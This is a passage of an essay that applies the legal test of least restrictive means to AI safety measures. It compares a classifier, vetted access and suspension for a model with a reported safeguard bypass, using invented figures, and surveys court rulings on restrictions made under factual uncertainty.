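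The target reading also allows more alternatives, which adds to an old complaint about the test. In 1979 the American judge Harry Blackmun remarked that any judge with some imagination could think of a slightly less drastic measure and use it to strike down a law. Courts often respond by keeping the test strict but accepting weaker evidence that a measure meets it. Bilchitz objects that this makes it unclear what the evidence is supposed to prove. His point matters for AI models, where the evidence is weak anyway. Deciding how much protection an alternative must give is separate from deciding how certain that protection must be.

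### Three ways to compare uncertain protection

Suppose a developer sells access to a model that can provide dangerous biological information, and a tester reports a way around its safeguards. The bypass may be narrow, working on a few questions (state N), or general, working on nearly all of them (state G). The developer can keep the model on sale behind its classifier, limit it to vetted users, or suspend it. In the invented figures below, protection is the percentage of harm averted, and burden runs from 0 to 100.

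| Measure | Protection in N | Protection in G | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 95 | 30 | 5 |
| Vetted access | 90 | 85 | 40 |
| Suspension | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Vetting keeps most attackers out whether the bypass is narrow or general, although one occasionally gets onto the list. The classifier works slightly better than vetting if the bypass is narrow and much worse if it is general.

The most cautious way to compare measures is an every-state rule, under which one measure protects at least as well as another only if it does so in every state that might be the true one. This rule requires no probability estimates, but it leaves many pairs unranked. The classifier leads vetted access by 5 points in N and trails it by 55 in G, so neither is at least as protective as the other. Such reversals become more likely as the number of possible states grows. If each of two measures had an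 even chance of leading in each of ten states, independently of the others, one of them would lead in all ten only about 0.2 per cent of the time. The order of real measures changes less from state to state than this, but one plausible state in which it reverses is enough to prevent a ranking.

An averaging rule weights each state by its probability. Let p now stand for the probability of G, rather than for protection as in the earlier formula. The classifier's average protection is

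95(1 − p) + 30p = 95 − 65p,

and that of vetted access is

90(1 − p) + 85p = 90 − 5p.

Given a value for p, this rule always produces a ranking or a tie, but that value may be little more than a guess.

Experts who can't agree on one probability may still agree on a range. A credible-range rule ranks one measure above another only if its average is at least as good at every probability in that range. If experts put p between 0.02 and 0.06, the classifier protects better throughout the range. If they put it between 0.10 and 0.30, vetted access protects better throughout. If they put it between 0.05 and 0.20, the rule doesn't rank the two measures, because their order changes within the range. Both averages change at a constant rate as p rises, so checking the two ends of the range is enough.

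This rule gives the same result as averaging if experts find only one value of p credible, and the same result as the every-state rule if they can't exclude any value from 0 to 1. The number of measures anyone can rank therefore depends on how much the experts know, and it falls gradually as their range of credible values widens.

### Where the readings disagree

On the same-protection reading, using averages, the classifier defeats vetted access if

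95 − 65p ≥ 90 − 5p, that is, p ≤ 1/12.

With a target of 80, the classifier only has to reach the target:

95 − 65p ≥ 80, that is, p ≤ 3/13.

When p is between about 0.08 and 0.23, the two readings give opposite results, so two judges could disagree even if they both accept every figure in the table. At p = 0.15, for example, the classifier averages 85.25 and vetted access averages 89.25. Vetted access passes on the same-protection reading because the classifier protects less, but it fails on the target reading because the classifier reaches the target of 80 with an eighth of the burden.

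| How protection is compared | Does the classifier defeat vetted access on the same-protection reading? | Does it with a target of 80? |
|---|---|---|
| In every state | No, since it gives 30 against 85 in G | No, since it gives only 30 in G |
| On average, with p = 0.15 | No, since it averages 85.25 against 89.25 | Yes |
| Over a credible range of 0.05 to 0.20 | Not established, since the order changes within the range | Yes, since its average never falls below 82 |

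Suspension passes the same-protection reading whatever p is, because nothing else averts all the harm. Pirker (2013) describes the general problem in *Proportionality Analysis and Models of Judicial Review*. As a government aims for more protection, fewer milder measures can match it, and at the highest level virtually no alternative is left. The measure then effectively passes the test whatever burden it imposes. With a target of 80, suspension fails whatever p is, because vetted access reaches at least 85 in both states at less than half the burden.

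However, the result depends on the target. If the target is 91 and p is 0.15, neither milder measure reaches it and suspension passes. An official who sees the figures first can choose a target that only the preferred measure meets, so the target reading requires the target to be set beforehand. A target set beforehand can still be wrong.

A target for average protection can also hide a bad outcome. At p = 0.15 the classifier comfortably meets the target, averting 85 per cent of the harm on average, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it averts only 30 per cent. If the harm is mass death, an official may want the target met in every state, and vetted access is then the least burdensome measure that qualifies. Averaging also assumes that the same amount of harm is at stake in both states. If a general bypass meant three times as much potential harm as a narrow one, the classifier would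 defeat vetted access on the same-protection reading only up to p = 1/34.

Suspension's perfect score is also an assumption, since users who lose a model may switch to an open-weight one that nobody monitors. Suppose this switching reduced suspension's protection to 85 in both states, and the figures for vetted access already accounted for it. Vetted access would then protect at least as well as suspension in each state, so suspension would fail even on the same-protection reading. A severe measure passes automatically on that reading only if it is actually the most protective one.

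### Burdens that share no scale

The burden column gives each measure a single number, although the measures burden different people. If the developer exempts vetted users from the classifier, vetted access may be less burdensome than the classifier for specialists such as biologists and security staff, but much more burdensome for everyone who isn't vetted.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a tenth of users are specialists who would all get onto the list. Under the classifier, each specialist loses 41 points and every other user loses 1, for an average loss of 5. Under vetted access, each specialist loses 4 points and every other user loses 44, for an average loss of 40. Someone who thinks specialists' work matters more can give their losses extra weight, but the order reverses only if a specialist's loss counts more than about ten times as much as another user's equal loss. People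 who disagree about the exact weight can still agree that it is below ten, so the credible-range rule works for weights as well as for probabilities.

This calculation still places all the losses on one scale, which may be impossible. Public health officials often rely on an "intervention ladder" from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, which ranks measures from least to most restrictive. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, distinguishes two ways to judge how restrictive such measures are. The quantitative interpretation considers how much a measure interferes with people's freedom. The qualitative one, which Byskov prefers, considers whether it restricts certain valuable freedoms. A classifier that blocks one request in 2,000 is mild in the quantitative sense, but it could be severe in the qualitative sense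 if the blocked requests come mainly from researchers investigating the model's dangers, since it would limit their freedom of inquiry.

If one measure reduces people's privacy and another reduces their access, there may be no fact about which is more restrictive. Vetted access, for example, may require users to hand over identity documents. Ríos Carrillo's *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* examines this "problem of comparability", the claim that judges can't balance conflicting constitutional principles that have no common scale. People usually raise the problem against the balancing step, but it also affects the least-restrictive test when measures impose different kinds of burden. Pirker notes that the test works only when two values are at stake, because it holds one constant and reduces the damage to the other. With a third value, such as the administrative cost of the alternative,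 judges need the weighing done in the balancing step.

Some burdens can be ranked without a scale for measuring them because one includes the other. Suspending a model takes it from everyone who would lose it under vetted access, and from the vetted users too. Vetted access is therefore the narrower restriction, but competition can make it worse than suspension for some people. A small security firm left off the list would have to compete with rivals who have the model, and might prefer that nobody had it.

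### Measures that lose in every state

A partial ranking can eliminate some measures, even though it doesn't always identify a single least restrictive one. Suppose a government proposes to ban all foreign users from the model in the example, and the ban has a protection of 60 in N and 55 in G and a burden of 50. Vetted access dominates the ban because it protects better in both states and burdens people less. On the same-protection reading, the ban fails under all three comparison rules, whatever the probability of G. It also fails with a target of 80.

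A measure can become dominated as technology improves. Anthropic's second generation of classifiers added less computation than the first and held up better against testers. A developer that kept using the first generation without a good reason would probably be running a dominated safeguard, and critics could say so without knowing how many attackers there are.

We also often know more about how much a measure restricts people than about how well it protects. When we know which of two measures is milder, we only need to ask whether the milder one protects well enough. On the target reading, the critic of a suspension needs evidence about only one alternative. Pirker describes a corresponding way to divide the burden of proof, in which those who challenge a measure name milder alternatives and those who defend it show what each alternative would achieve and how much it would restrict people.

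This advantage has limits, because some burdens are as hard to observe as averted attacks. Nobody can count the flaws that an excluded defender would have found, or the studies that a biologist didn't begin. A comparison based only on recorded burdens would favour measures whose burdens are hard to record. The critic also has to show that the alternative is feasible. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), which concerns systems that infer people's personal attributes, recommends comparing feasible options in the setting where people will use them, including who bears the errors and burdens. It also recommends counting a benefit demonstrated independently of a disputed inference. Likewise, vetted access in the example averts at least 85 per cent of the harm whether or not the bypass is general, so the dispute about the bypass doesn't justify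 disregarding that protection.

Elimination is most useful against careless restrictions, because a competent government or developer will seldom propose something that is worse on every count. On the same-protection reading, the every-state comparison does not eliminate the classifier, vetted access or suspension. Choosing among the remaining measures requires a further rule about how much risk to accept.

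### Proportionality in AI evaluations

Researchers have tried to apply the proportionality test to AI in a narrower setting. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and EU law requires these demands to be proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how a regulator could decide which evaluations to demand. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, but the Commission says in *New paper in Science* (2026) that the paper does not represent the office's views.

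Their test is the same-protection reading, but it replaces protection with informational value, which is what an evaluation reveals about the risk it is meant to assess. A suitable evaluation must provide a minimum amount of informational value, which they judge by whether the evaluation is realistic, sensitive to changes in the model's performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. Its burden includes the developer's money, computing and staff time, and its intrusiveness, for example if evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model. An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome.

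On a graph of burden against informational value, the necessary evaluations form a line called the Pareto frontier. Along this line, a regulator can get more information only by accepting more burden, so balancing means choosing a point on it. In the biology model example, at p = 0.15, all three measures lie on such a frontier. The least-restrictive test eliminates none of them, so the regulator has to choose among them by balancing.

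Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three methods for testing whether a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap but shows the model the relevant code, so a model's failure suggests low risk, but its success reveals little. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work, but evaluators must set up several connected systems. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives statistically stronger results, apparently at the highest cost. According to the researchers, each method includes evaluations that provide a level of information no other method can match at lower cost. All three therefore contain necessary evaluations, so the test doesn't select one method over the others.

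They suggest starting with the method that takes the fewest resources and demanding more only if the model does well or the result is unclear. This works for evaluations because a model that fails an easy version of a task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. It works less well for restrictions, because a regulator may discover through an attack that a mild safeguard was inadequate, while starting with an inadequate test only loses some time. Evaluations are also easier to compare, since a developer can run all three on the same model but can't both sell and suspend that model in the same month to see which works better.

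Even in this easier setting, Mougan and colleagues do not say how much information is enough for suitability, and they give no method for deciding when two evaluations are equally informative. Informational value has several dimensions, so one evaluation may be more realistic and another more reliable. Mougan and colleagues would treat evaluations as equal if the difference is negligible, but where the evidence is incomplete or ambiguous, somebody has to make a normative judgement about whether a difference matters. They compare the three cyber methods qualitatively, without measuring their informational value, and call the case a simplified example. The paper makes clear what a regulator would have to measure, but it doesn't yet provide a procedure that would lead two regulators to the same answer.

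### When the comparison has meaning

"Least restrictive" has a definite meaning when the ranking of measures holds across every possibility that informed people still find credible. They need to agree on how to read the term and, if they use a target, on its level. The order of burdens also has to hold for each affected group, or at least for any weights that people could reasonably defend. The exact effects can then remain unknown. In the example, with a target of 80, vetted access ranks ahead of suspension even if nobody has any idea whether the bypass is general.

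When the order changes within the credible range, it matters whether anyone can narrow the range soon. Suppose p is 0.15, and a week of testing would reveal a general bypass 80 per cent of the time if there were one. If the testers find nothing, the probability of G falls to

(0.15 × 0.2) / (0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85) ≈ 0.034.

That is below 1/12, so the classifier now rules out vetted access on the same-protection reading too. During that week, nobody had established which measure was least restrictive, but the question still made sense. But when the ranking depends on attacks that nobody has discovered or on catastrophes too rare to count, no test could settle it in time.

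In that position, the sceptical lawyers are right about the measures that remain unranked, but not about the dominated ones. An official who suspends a model can truthfully say that nobody has shown a milder measure to be as protective, but has no evidence for the much stronger claim that no milder measure would have been as protective.

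## What have courts done when the facts could not be established?

A government that can say only that nobody has shown a milder measure to be as protective will win in some courts and lose in others, depending largely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose experts think there is a 30 to 70 per cent chance that a milder measure would have worked as well. The government loses if it must prove that the chance is below 50 per cent, but wins if the challengers must prove that it is above 50 per cent. If the experts' range were 10 to 30 per cent, the government would win whoever had the burden.

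In *Uncertainty and Risks*, Pinard treats the burden of proof as a decision about who bears the consequences of scientific uncertainty. In her account, courts decide this by judging which side would suffer less from a mistaken ruling. The public may stay exposed to a real danger if the government has the burden, while the people under the restriction may give up a freedom for nothing if the burden is theirs.

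Courts have sometimes held the uncertainty against those defending a restriction and sometimes against those challenging it. None of the rulings discussed here concerned AI, but in each the court reviewed a restriction that depended on a fact nobody could establish.

### Rulings that put the risk on the government

Canada's Supreme Court started with a demanding rule about evidence. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), it struck down a statutory presumption that anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to sell them. The Court said that evidence for a restriction should be "cogent and persuasive" and make clear what would happen with and without the restriction. Pinard points out that this seems to assume that the government fully understands both the harm and its remedy. Applied rigidly, the rule would stop governments from acting against any danger that science had not yet confirmed. The Court soon relaxed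 the rule, though not in every case.

In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), tobacco companies challenged a federal law that banned tobacco advertising and required unattributed health warnings. Scientists could not say exactly why people smoke, or how much difference a ban or a warning would make. *Proportionality and precaution* (Friedman and Sangiuliano, 2025) reports that all the judges thought this uncertainty called for some deference, or accepting the legislature's view of the facts within some range. But the majority would not defer on whether the ban had to be total, because the government, which had also withheld documents about the alternatives it had considered, had given no argument for that. The majority struck down the ban and said that Parliament could not decide for itself how far to intrude on rights.

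*Carter* (2015) concerned the criminal ban on helping another person die. The government feared that any exception would expose vulnerable people to abuse, and the evidence on this conflicted. The Court asked for "demonstration, not intuition" and held the ban unjustified. *Chaoulli* (2005) concerned Quebec's ban on private medical insurance. It was uncertain whether such insurance would weaken the public health service. The province's witnesses predicted that it would but could not cite specific facts, and the Court struck down the ban.

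Friedman and Sangiuliano find *Carter* and *Chaoulli* hard to reconcile with cases in which the same court accepted a reasonable fear of harm. A partial explanation is that other places had already tried the less restrictive option. Several countries and American states allowed assisted dying under safeguards, and the trial judge in *Carter* had examined how those safeguards worked. Many countries had private health insurance alongside a public system. The effects in Canada were still uncertain, but the government was asking judges to give its fears more weight than the evidence from those places.

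Lower courts have also refused to uphold restrictions merely because a government appealed to caution. Governments often invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not bar action against a serious possible harm. Labelle Eastaugh's *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights* cites two rulings in which this argument failed. In 2019, in a case brought by a vaping association, a Quebec court ruled that the province did not show minimal impairment by declaring itself cautious about potential and unknown risks. In 2020, an Ontario judge rejected a rule that prevented anyone with only one eye from meeting the vision requirements for a driver's licence.

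In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to children. Psychologists disagreed about whether such games make children aggressive. The state's studies mostly showed correlations, and the effects they found were small and similar to those of cartoons. California argued that a legislature may choose between competing studies, but the majority said that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty", so ambiguous proof was not enough. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented. He said that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to settle the scientific dispute, and he would have deferred to the legislature, which had the support of professional associations.

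In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the uncertainty was about an alternative to the law. Congress had made it a crime for commercial websites to show material harmful to children unless they took steps such as asking visitors for a credit card. The challengers said that parents could install filtering software instead. Nobody knew precisely how well filters worked, but the majority held that the government had to prove them less effective and had not done so. Filters could also block foreign sites, which the law could not do.

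The trial court's findings in *Ashcroft* were already five years old, and the majority accepted that they might no longer describe the internet. The majority kept the law suspended and sent the case back for a trial on current technology. In 2007 the trial judge again found filters more effective than the law, which never took effect. The uncertainty therefore counted against the government for almost a decade, during which children had only the protection their parents installed.

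### Rulings that put the risk on the people restricted

In *Irwin Toy* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada began to move away from requiring strict proof. Quebec had banned advertising aimed at children under 13, and a toy company argued that the evidence did not support that age limit. Some of the children covered might not have needed protection. The Court upheld the ban because the evidence did not establish any one age as the right limit, and judges who chose a different age would only be replacing the legislature's estimate with their own.

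In *Butler* (1992), the owner of an adult video shop challenged the criminal law on obscenity. Studies could not establish that obscene material leads to harm against women and children, but the Court required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm". It upheld the law because Parliament had a reasonable basis for believing that it does. *Harper* (2004) applied the same reasoning to limits on what outside groups could spend on election advertising. Nobody had shown that rich groups would dominate elections without the limits, but the Court accepted that the fear was reasonable and the possible harm was serious.

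The corresponding American case is *Turner Broadcasting* (1997). Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it predicted that many stations would otherwise lose viewers and revenue, and that some would fail. In 1994 the Supreme Court sent the case back for more evidence. In 1997 it upheld the rule by five votes to four. The majority asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, a test Congress could meet even if its prediction was wrong.

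The judges in *Turner* applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny and covers rules that burden speech without targeting its content, so the government did not have to choose the least restrictive means. When California relied on *Turner* in *Brown*, the majority replied that strict scrutiny required more than the predictions that had been sufficient under intermediate scrutiny.

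The choice between these levels of review can therefore settle a case before anyone examines the facts. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court reviewed a Texas law that required many pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The challengers proposed filters as an alternative, as in *Ashcroft*. But six justices held that the law burdened adults' access only incidentally, so intermediate scrutiny applied. Texas did not have to prove that filters would be less effective, and it won. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the state should have had to show it could not protect children with less burden on adults. The majority also thought that smartphones and streaming had transformed the problem since 2004, but under intermediate scrutiny it did not have to determine whether filters had kept pace.

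Germany's Federal Constitutional Court deferred to the legislature even where the penalty was criminal. In its *Cannabis* decision (1994), it upheld the ban on possessing and dealing in cannabis. Experts disagreed about how dangerous the drug was and whether criminal penalties reduced its use better than a more liberal policy would. The judges held that the legislature could choose as long as the scientific evidence did not clearly favour either policy. They limited the harm from a possible mistake by expecting prosecutors generally to drop cases involving small amounts for occasional personal use, and they told the legislature to keep monitoring the ban's effects.

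### The pandemic rulings

COVID-19 cases were harder for courts because the harm was grave, the restrictions affected nearly everyone and there was little time for research. In spring 2020, Newfoundland and Labrador barred most non-residents from entering the province. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, wanted to join her family after her mother's death. Officials refused her request, then let her in ten days later.

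Taylor argued that the ban violated her constitutional right to move within Canada. The province could have admitted visitors and required them to isolate, but nobody knew how well isolation would contain the virus. According to York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), the first judge applied the least-restrictive test and found that no less restrictive measure would have been an effective substitute. Friedman and Sangiuliano describe the reasoning behind this finding as deference, because the judge accepted the province's expert evidence and said that public health officials should err on the side of caution until more evidence arrived.

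Other Canadian judges reasoned similarly. In *Gateway Bible*, churches challenged Manitoba's limits on outdoor gatherings, and the evidence could not establish whether the virus spread outdoors. The Court of Appeal upheld the limits because officials could not easily enforce distancing and masks in public places. In *Trinity Bible Chapel*, Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld limits on indoor and outdoor gatherings. The court let the province rely on a reasoned apprehension of harm when judging alternatives, but still required some evidence that the limits were a reasonable way to reach their goal.

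The Supreme Court of Canada decided Taylor's case on 13 February 2026. The nine judges disagreed about which clause of the constitution protects travel between provinces, but all agreed that the ban limited the right and that the limit was justified. According to iNFOnews, the majority wrote of "a lack of concrete medical and scientific evidence" in the early days of the pandemic. Torys' *Supreme Court gives guidance on mobility rights and bilingual Charter interpretation* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that the province's population was unusually vulnerable and its hospitals had little capacity for a large outbreak.

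The province and several interveners had asked the court to make the precautionary principle part of the *Oakes* test, but the majority refused. According to the law firm BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026), the majority held that the test was already flexible enough, since judges give governments considerable deference on complex policy when the evidence is inconclusive. The majority also said several times that judges should not use hindsight.

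Labelle Eastaugh had argued for much the same position before the ruling. He distinguishes a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty does not rule out action, from strong versions, under which uncertainty is itself a reason to act. The weak version adds almost nothing to existing law, because Canadian courts have never required certainty. A strong version could undermine the proportionality test. If governments had a duty to act against uncertain dangers, fulfilling that duty could count as a legitimate aim, and any measure that reduced the danger would serve it. He found that judges in the pandemic cases had often moved from the weak version to a strong one without noticing.

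Germany's Constitutional Court explained more fully when it would defer to lawmakers in its "federal emergency brake" decision of November 2021. The case concerned a federal law from that April, which applied wherever weekly new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. The law imposed a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and limited private meetings to one household plus one other person. Scientists agreed that fewer contacts meant fewer infections, but they could not say how much further a curfew would reduce them.

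The judges said that, as a rule, when a restriction is serious, unclear facts may not simply count against the people it limits. They made an exception for when a legislature is protecting something of great constitutional weight, such as life and health, and can form only a limited picture of the facts. Judges then ask whether its forecast was tenable on the information available. The curfew met this standard because the legislature wanted to prevent evening gatherings in private homes and could reasonably think that a curfew would work better than policing each home. The curfew had some exceptions, and the law expired after about ten weeks. The Court added that a restriction may become unconstitutional later if its assumptions no longer hold.

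Under the least-restrictive test, the Court counted an alternative against the curfew only if it was clearly as effective in every respect. This adds a high standard of proof to the same-protection reading. Few alternatives can meet that standard when effects are uncertain, so a government that has satisfied the conditions for deference will nearly always pass this step. Individuals are protected mainly by those earlier conditions and by the final balancing.

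### When a risk is more than hypothetical

EU courts have focused on how much evidence of a danger the authorities need before they may act. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the drug company challenged a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The authorities feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related human medicines useless. Nobody had proved that this happened, and the EU's own scientific committee had reviewed new Danish evidence and advised that the additive posed no immediate risk.

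The Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court at the time, upheld the ban. It ruled that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support, but need not wait for full scientific proof if the data available at the time adequately support the existence of a risk. Authorities may also depart from their scientific advisers' opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific weight. In this case they had studies and expert reports suggesting that resistance might transfer, so the court resolved the remaining uncertainty against Pfizer.

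Under the *Pfizer* rule, authorities must first show that a risk is plausible. The burden then shifts to the challenger, who must show under the EU's usual light review that the measure is manifestly inappropriate. A laboratory result, a single case and an expert's reasoned extrapolation all go beyond conjecture to some degree, but the judgment gives no scale for deciding which of them is enough to make a risk more than "hypothetical".

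In *Pesce* (2016), the Court of Justice upheld a European Commission order to remove every plant that could host the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* within 100 metres of an infected one, even if it looked healthy. Scientists had found a correlation between the bacterium and the disease killing olive trees in southern Italy, but had not proved that it was the cause. Growers objected that felling healthy trees was unnecessary. The court disagreed because newly infected trees may show no symptoms, the insects that carry the bacterium can reach nearby plants, and no treatment could cure an infected tree in the field.

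The judges added a condition that the Commission must amend the rules if new data change the assessment of the risk or show that milder measures can contain it. An amendment would come too late for growers who have already lost their trees, although the Court said that the rules' lack of a compensation scheme did not exclude a right to compensation.

### Does deference let judges reach any result?

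Courts that defer to lawmakers in some cases but not others need a way to decide when to defer. The legal scholar Guy Davidov, whom Friedman and Sangiuliano quote, thinks that Canada's Supreme Court lacks one. If nothing determines when judges must defer, deference becomes a tool that is "powerful when they want it, meaningless when they don't", which undermines its purpose of keeping judges from substituting their own preferences for those of elected lawmakers.

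In *Thomson Newspapers* (1998), the Court struck down a ban on publishing opinion polls in the last three days of a campaign because it found the government's fear that inaccurate polls would mislead voters too speculative. In *Bryan* (2007), it upheld a ban on reporting results from eastern Canada while people were still voting further west. Nobody had shown that early results change how people vote, but the Court accepted as a matter of logic and common sense that they would damage confidence in elections. Friedman and Sangiuliano cannot see why the Court considered only the first fear speculative.

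The Court distinguished *Bryan* from *Thomson Newspapers* by how speculative the harm was. It could instead have compared the burdens of the two bans, since the ban in *Bryan* delayed information by a few hours, while the one in *Thomson Newspapers* kept it from voters until after they had voted. The lighter burden would have been a sensible reason for accepting weaker evidence in *Bryan*.

Friedman and Sangiuliano also find that courts do not always apply deference at the same step of the test. In *Butler*, deference helped the government show that its law would serve its aim, while in the election cases it was mostly background to the whole analysis. The judges in Taylor's first hearing and in *Gateway Bible* applied precaution when considering alternatives, but a Saskatchewan judge applied it to the entire test in *Grandel*, a case about limits on protests. A judge who can choose the step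 at which to relax the standard can usually choose one that changes the outcome.

They add that no Canadian court had pushed back against the pandemic restrictions. This is weaker evidence than it may seem for Davidov's criticism that judges defer selectively, because a long run of government victories suggests that they deferred consistently, perhaps too much. One would also expect such a run if most of the restrictions were justified.

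Courts defend deference to legislatures mainly on the ground that legislatures are better at finding facts. Judges hear from two parties and a handful of experts, and have no staff to run studies. In *Turner*, the majority said that Congress is far better equipped than courts to gather and evaluate large amounts of data on complex, changing industries. *Irwin Toy* adds that when evidence cannot settle where to draw a line, the choice should fall to legislators, because voters can remove them if they choose badly.

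These arguments are strongest when the other institution has used its advantage. Congress had held years of hearings before *Turner*, and the German legislature had heard experts on the emergency brake. The arguments are weaker when an official has not considered the question at all, because the court then has no judgment to defer to. In 2025 Nova Scotia banned people from entering the woods because of the danger of wildfires. The province's Supreme Court held the order unreasonable, partly because there was no evidence that the minister had considered people's right to move about, according to Western Standard's *Nova Scotia 'walking in the woods ban' struck down by court*.

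The democratic argument also does not cover every decision. Newfoundland's chief medical officer imposed the travel ban under a power the legislature had given her. She had expertise, but voters could not remove her, and the people it affected most lived in other provinces.

The Supreme Court's ruling in Taylor's case leaves Davidov's criticism largely unanswered. The majority described the existing test as flexible, which avoided giving governments a new way to justify restrictions, but Davidov objects to that flexibility. American judges have clearer instructions once they have chosen a level of scrutiny. Yet *Ashcroft* and *Paxton* both concerned laws to keep children from online pornography, and their results were opposite in large part because the judges chose different levels. Some scholars have proposed more explicit rules, such as tying deference to how serious and likely the harm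 is.

### What the rulings have in common

No court in these cases required the government to be certain about a measure's effects. Even the strict Canadian standard is normally the balance of probabilities. But no court accepted a bare assertion of danger either. Between these limits, courts differed widely on how much evidence was enough. A reasonable belief was sufficient in *Butler*, while California lost in *Brown* despite having many studies.

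Judges generally assess a decision by what its makers could have known at the time. This protects a government that acted early and turned out to be wrong. It does not entitle the government to keep relying on the old facts, as the remand in *Ashcroft* and the condition in *Pesce* show.

It often matters whether the government could have reduced the uncertainty. Courts upheld the pandemic restrictions when research could not have produced answers in time. They ruled against Canada's tobacco advertising ban after the government had withheld what it knew about alternatives, and against the Nova Scotia order because a minister had not considered its effect on people's rights. This pattern has exceptions. The German judges still deferred in 1994, although scientists had studied cannabis for decades.

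Short duration helped justify the travel ban and the German curfew, but it is not required, since courts upheld the laws in *Butler*, *Harper* and *Turner* without a comparable end date. The gravity of the harm mattered more across these cases, but no court has said how far it can make up for missing evidence.

A government can win such a case without anyone learning whether its measure was the least restrictive one that would have worked. Judges usually decide only that lawmakers could reasonably have believed it was, and in *Turner* and *Paxton* they did not even require that.

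## What can justify a tight restriction when nobody knows its effects?

A court can uphold a restriction because lawmakers could reasonably have thought it necessary, but that standard is little help to an official who has to decide this week whether to suspend a model. The official needs a reason to act, or not to act, without knowing what the effects will be. Lawyers and decision theorists have proposed several such reasons, and they disagree mainly about whether uncertainty should count for or against the restriction.

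### Doubt as a reason for freedom

Under a presumption for liberty, a restriction fails unless the government can support it with evidence. *Proportionality during Times of Crisis* (Ondřejek and Horák, 2024) describes this as the ordinary logic of the proportionality test, under which the government should lose if it remains uncertain whether the measure passes every step.

The best argument for the presumption against restriction is that a restriction's harms are more certain than its benefits. Suspending a model takes a tool away from a security firm that uses it, but the attack that the suspension was meant to stop might never have happened. There are also endless dangers that nobody can rule out, so a government that could restrict whatever it couldn't prove safe could restrict nearly anything. And the presumption gives the government a reason to investigate, which it has the staff, the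 money and the power to demand documents to do.

Some scholars would instead make the challenger prove that a restriction is disproportionate whenever the facts are uncertain. Judges would then no longer choose when to defer. Friedman and Sangiuliano reject this because it would devalue constitutional rights and favour the government, which can usually afford more litigation than the people it restricts. Challengers would also have to prove a negative about a measure that the government adopted because nobody knew what it would do.

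The presumption is a problem for some harms because the proof arrives only with the harm. Ondřejek and Horák discuss a German law, struck down by the Constitutional Court in 2006, that let the authorities shoot down a hijacked plane if someone meant to use it as a weapon. Requiring near-certainty would let officials fire only seconds before the plane hit a building, while requiring a reasonable assumption would let them fire as soon as they suspected a hijacking, when the passengers might still regain control. Similarly, near-certainty that a model helps someone spread a disease might come only with an outbreak.

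Defenders of the presumption can reply that laboratory results and tests on earlier models can also rebut it, so proof of a catastrophe isn't required. How far this reply succeeds depends on the standard of proof. If the pooled estimate from the trial of AI help for laboratory novices is treated as a rough probability distribution, the probability that AI helps at all is about six in seven. That would be enough for a government that had to show this on the balance of probabilities, but not for one held to the 95 per cent standard common in science. Even meeting the standard would not show that the help is large enough to justify withholding a model.

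The presumption also fits state orders better than a developer's decisions, because a company that withholds its own model is using its own freedom, even if its customers suffer.

### Heavier restrictions, firmer premises

In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposes that the more heavily a measure interferes with a right, the more certain the government must be of the premises behind it. A presumption that treats every restriction alike would instead require as much evidence for a classifier as for a suspension.

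Alexy builds this rule into a formula for the balancing step of the proportionality test:

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ · Wᵢ · Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ · Wⱼ · Rⱼ).

The top line concerns the right. Iᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with it, Wᵢ is how important the right is apart from this case, and Rᵢ is how reliable the assumptions about the interference are. The bottom line has the same quantities for the government's aim, where Iⱼ is how seriously the aim would suffer if the government did nothing. Each I and W can be light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). Each R can be reliable (1), plausible (½) or merely not evidently false (¼).

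The right prevails if the result is above 1, and the aim prevails if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, there is a stalemate, and the legislature may choose whether to adopt the measure. Alexy explains this in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* in answer to critics who fear that his theory leaves elected lawmakers nothing to decide.

His worked example is the German cannabis ruling. The judges accepted the legislature's factual assumptions as plausible, so Rⱼ is ½, while the ban's effect on freedom was certain, so Rᵢ is 1. Alexy treats the two sides as equally important in general, and the danger to public health can be at most serious. If the ban interfered moderately with freedom, the result is

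(2 · 1) / (4 · ½) = 1,

and the legislature was free to choose. If the interference had been serious, the result would have been 2 and the ban unconstitutional. Alexy infers that the judges, who upheld the ban, must have considered the interference no more than moderate.

The same calculation can be applied to the invented example of a model with a possible bypass. Suppose suspension is a serious interference, vetted access a moderate one and the classifier a light one, and the feared harm is serious. If the evidence of a general bypass is plausible, suspension scores 2, vetted access 1 and the classifier ½. The government may not suspend the model, may choose vetted access, and has good reason to require the classifier. If the evidence is only "not evidently false", all three scores double, and only the classifier remains permissible.

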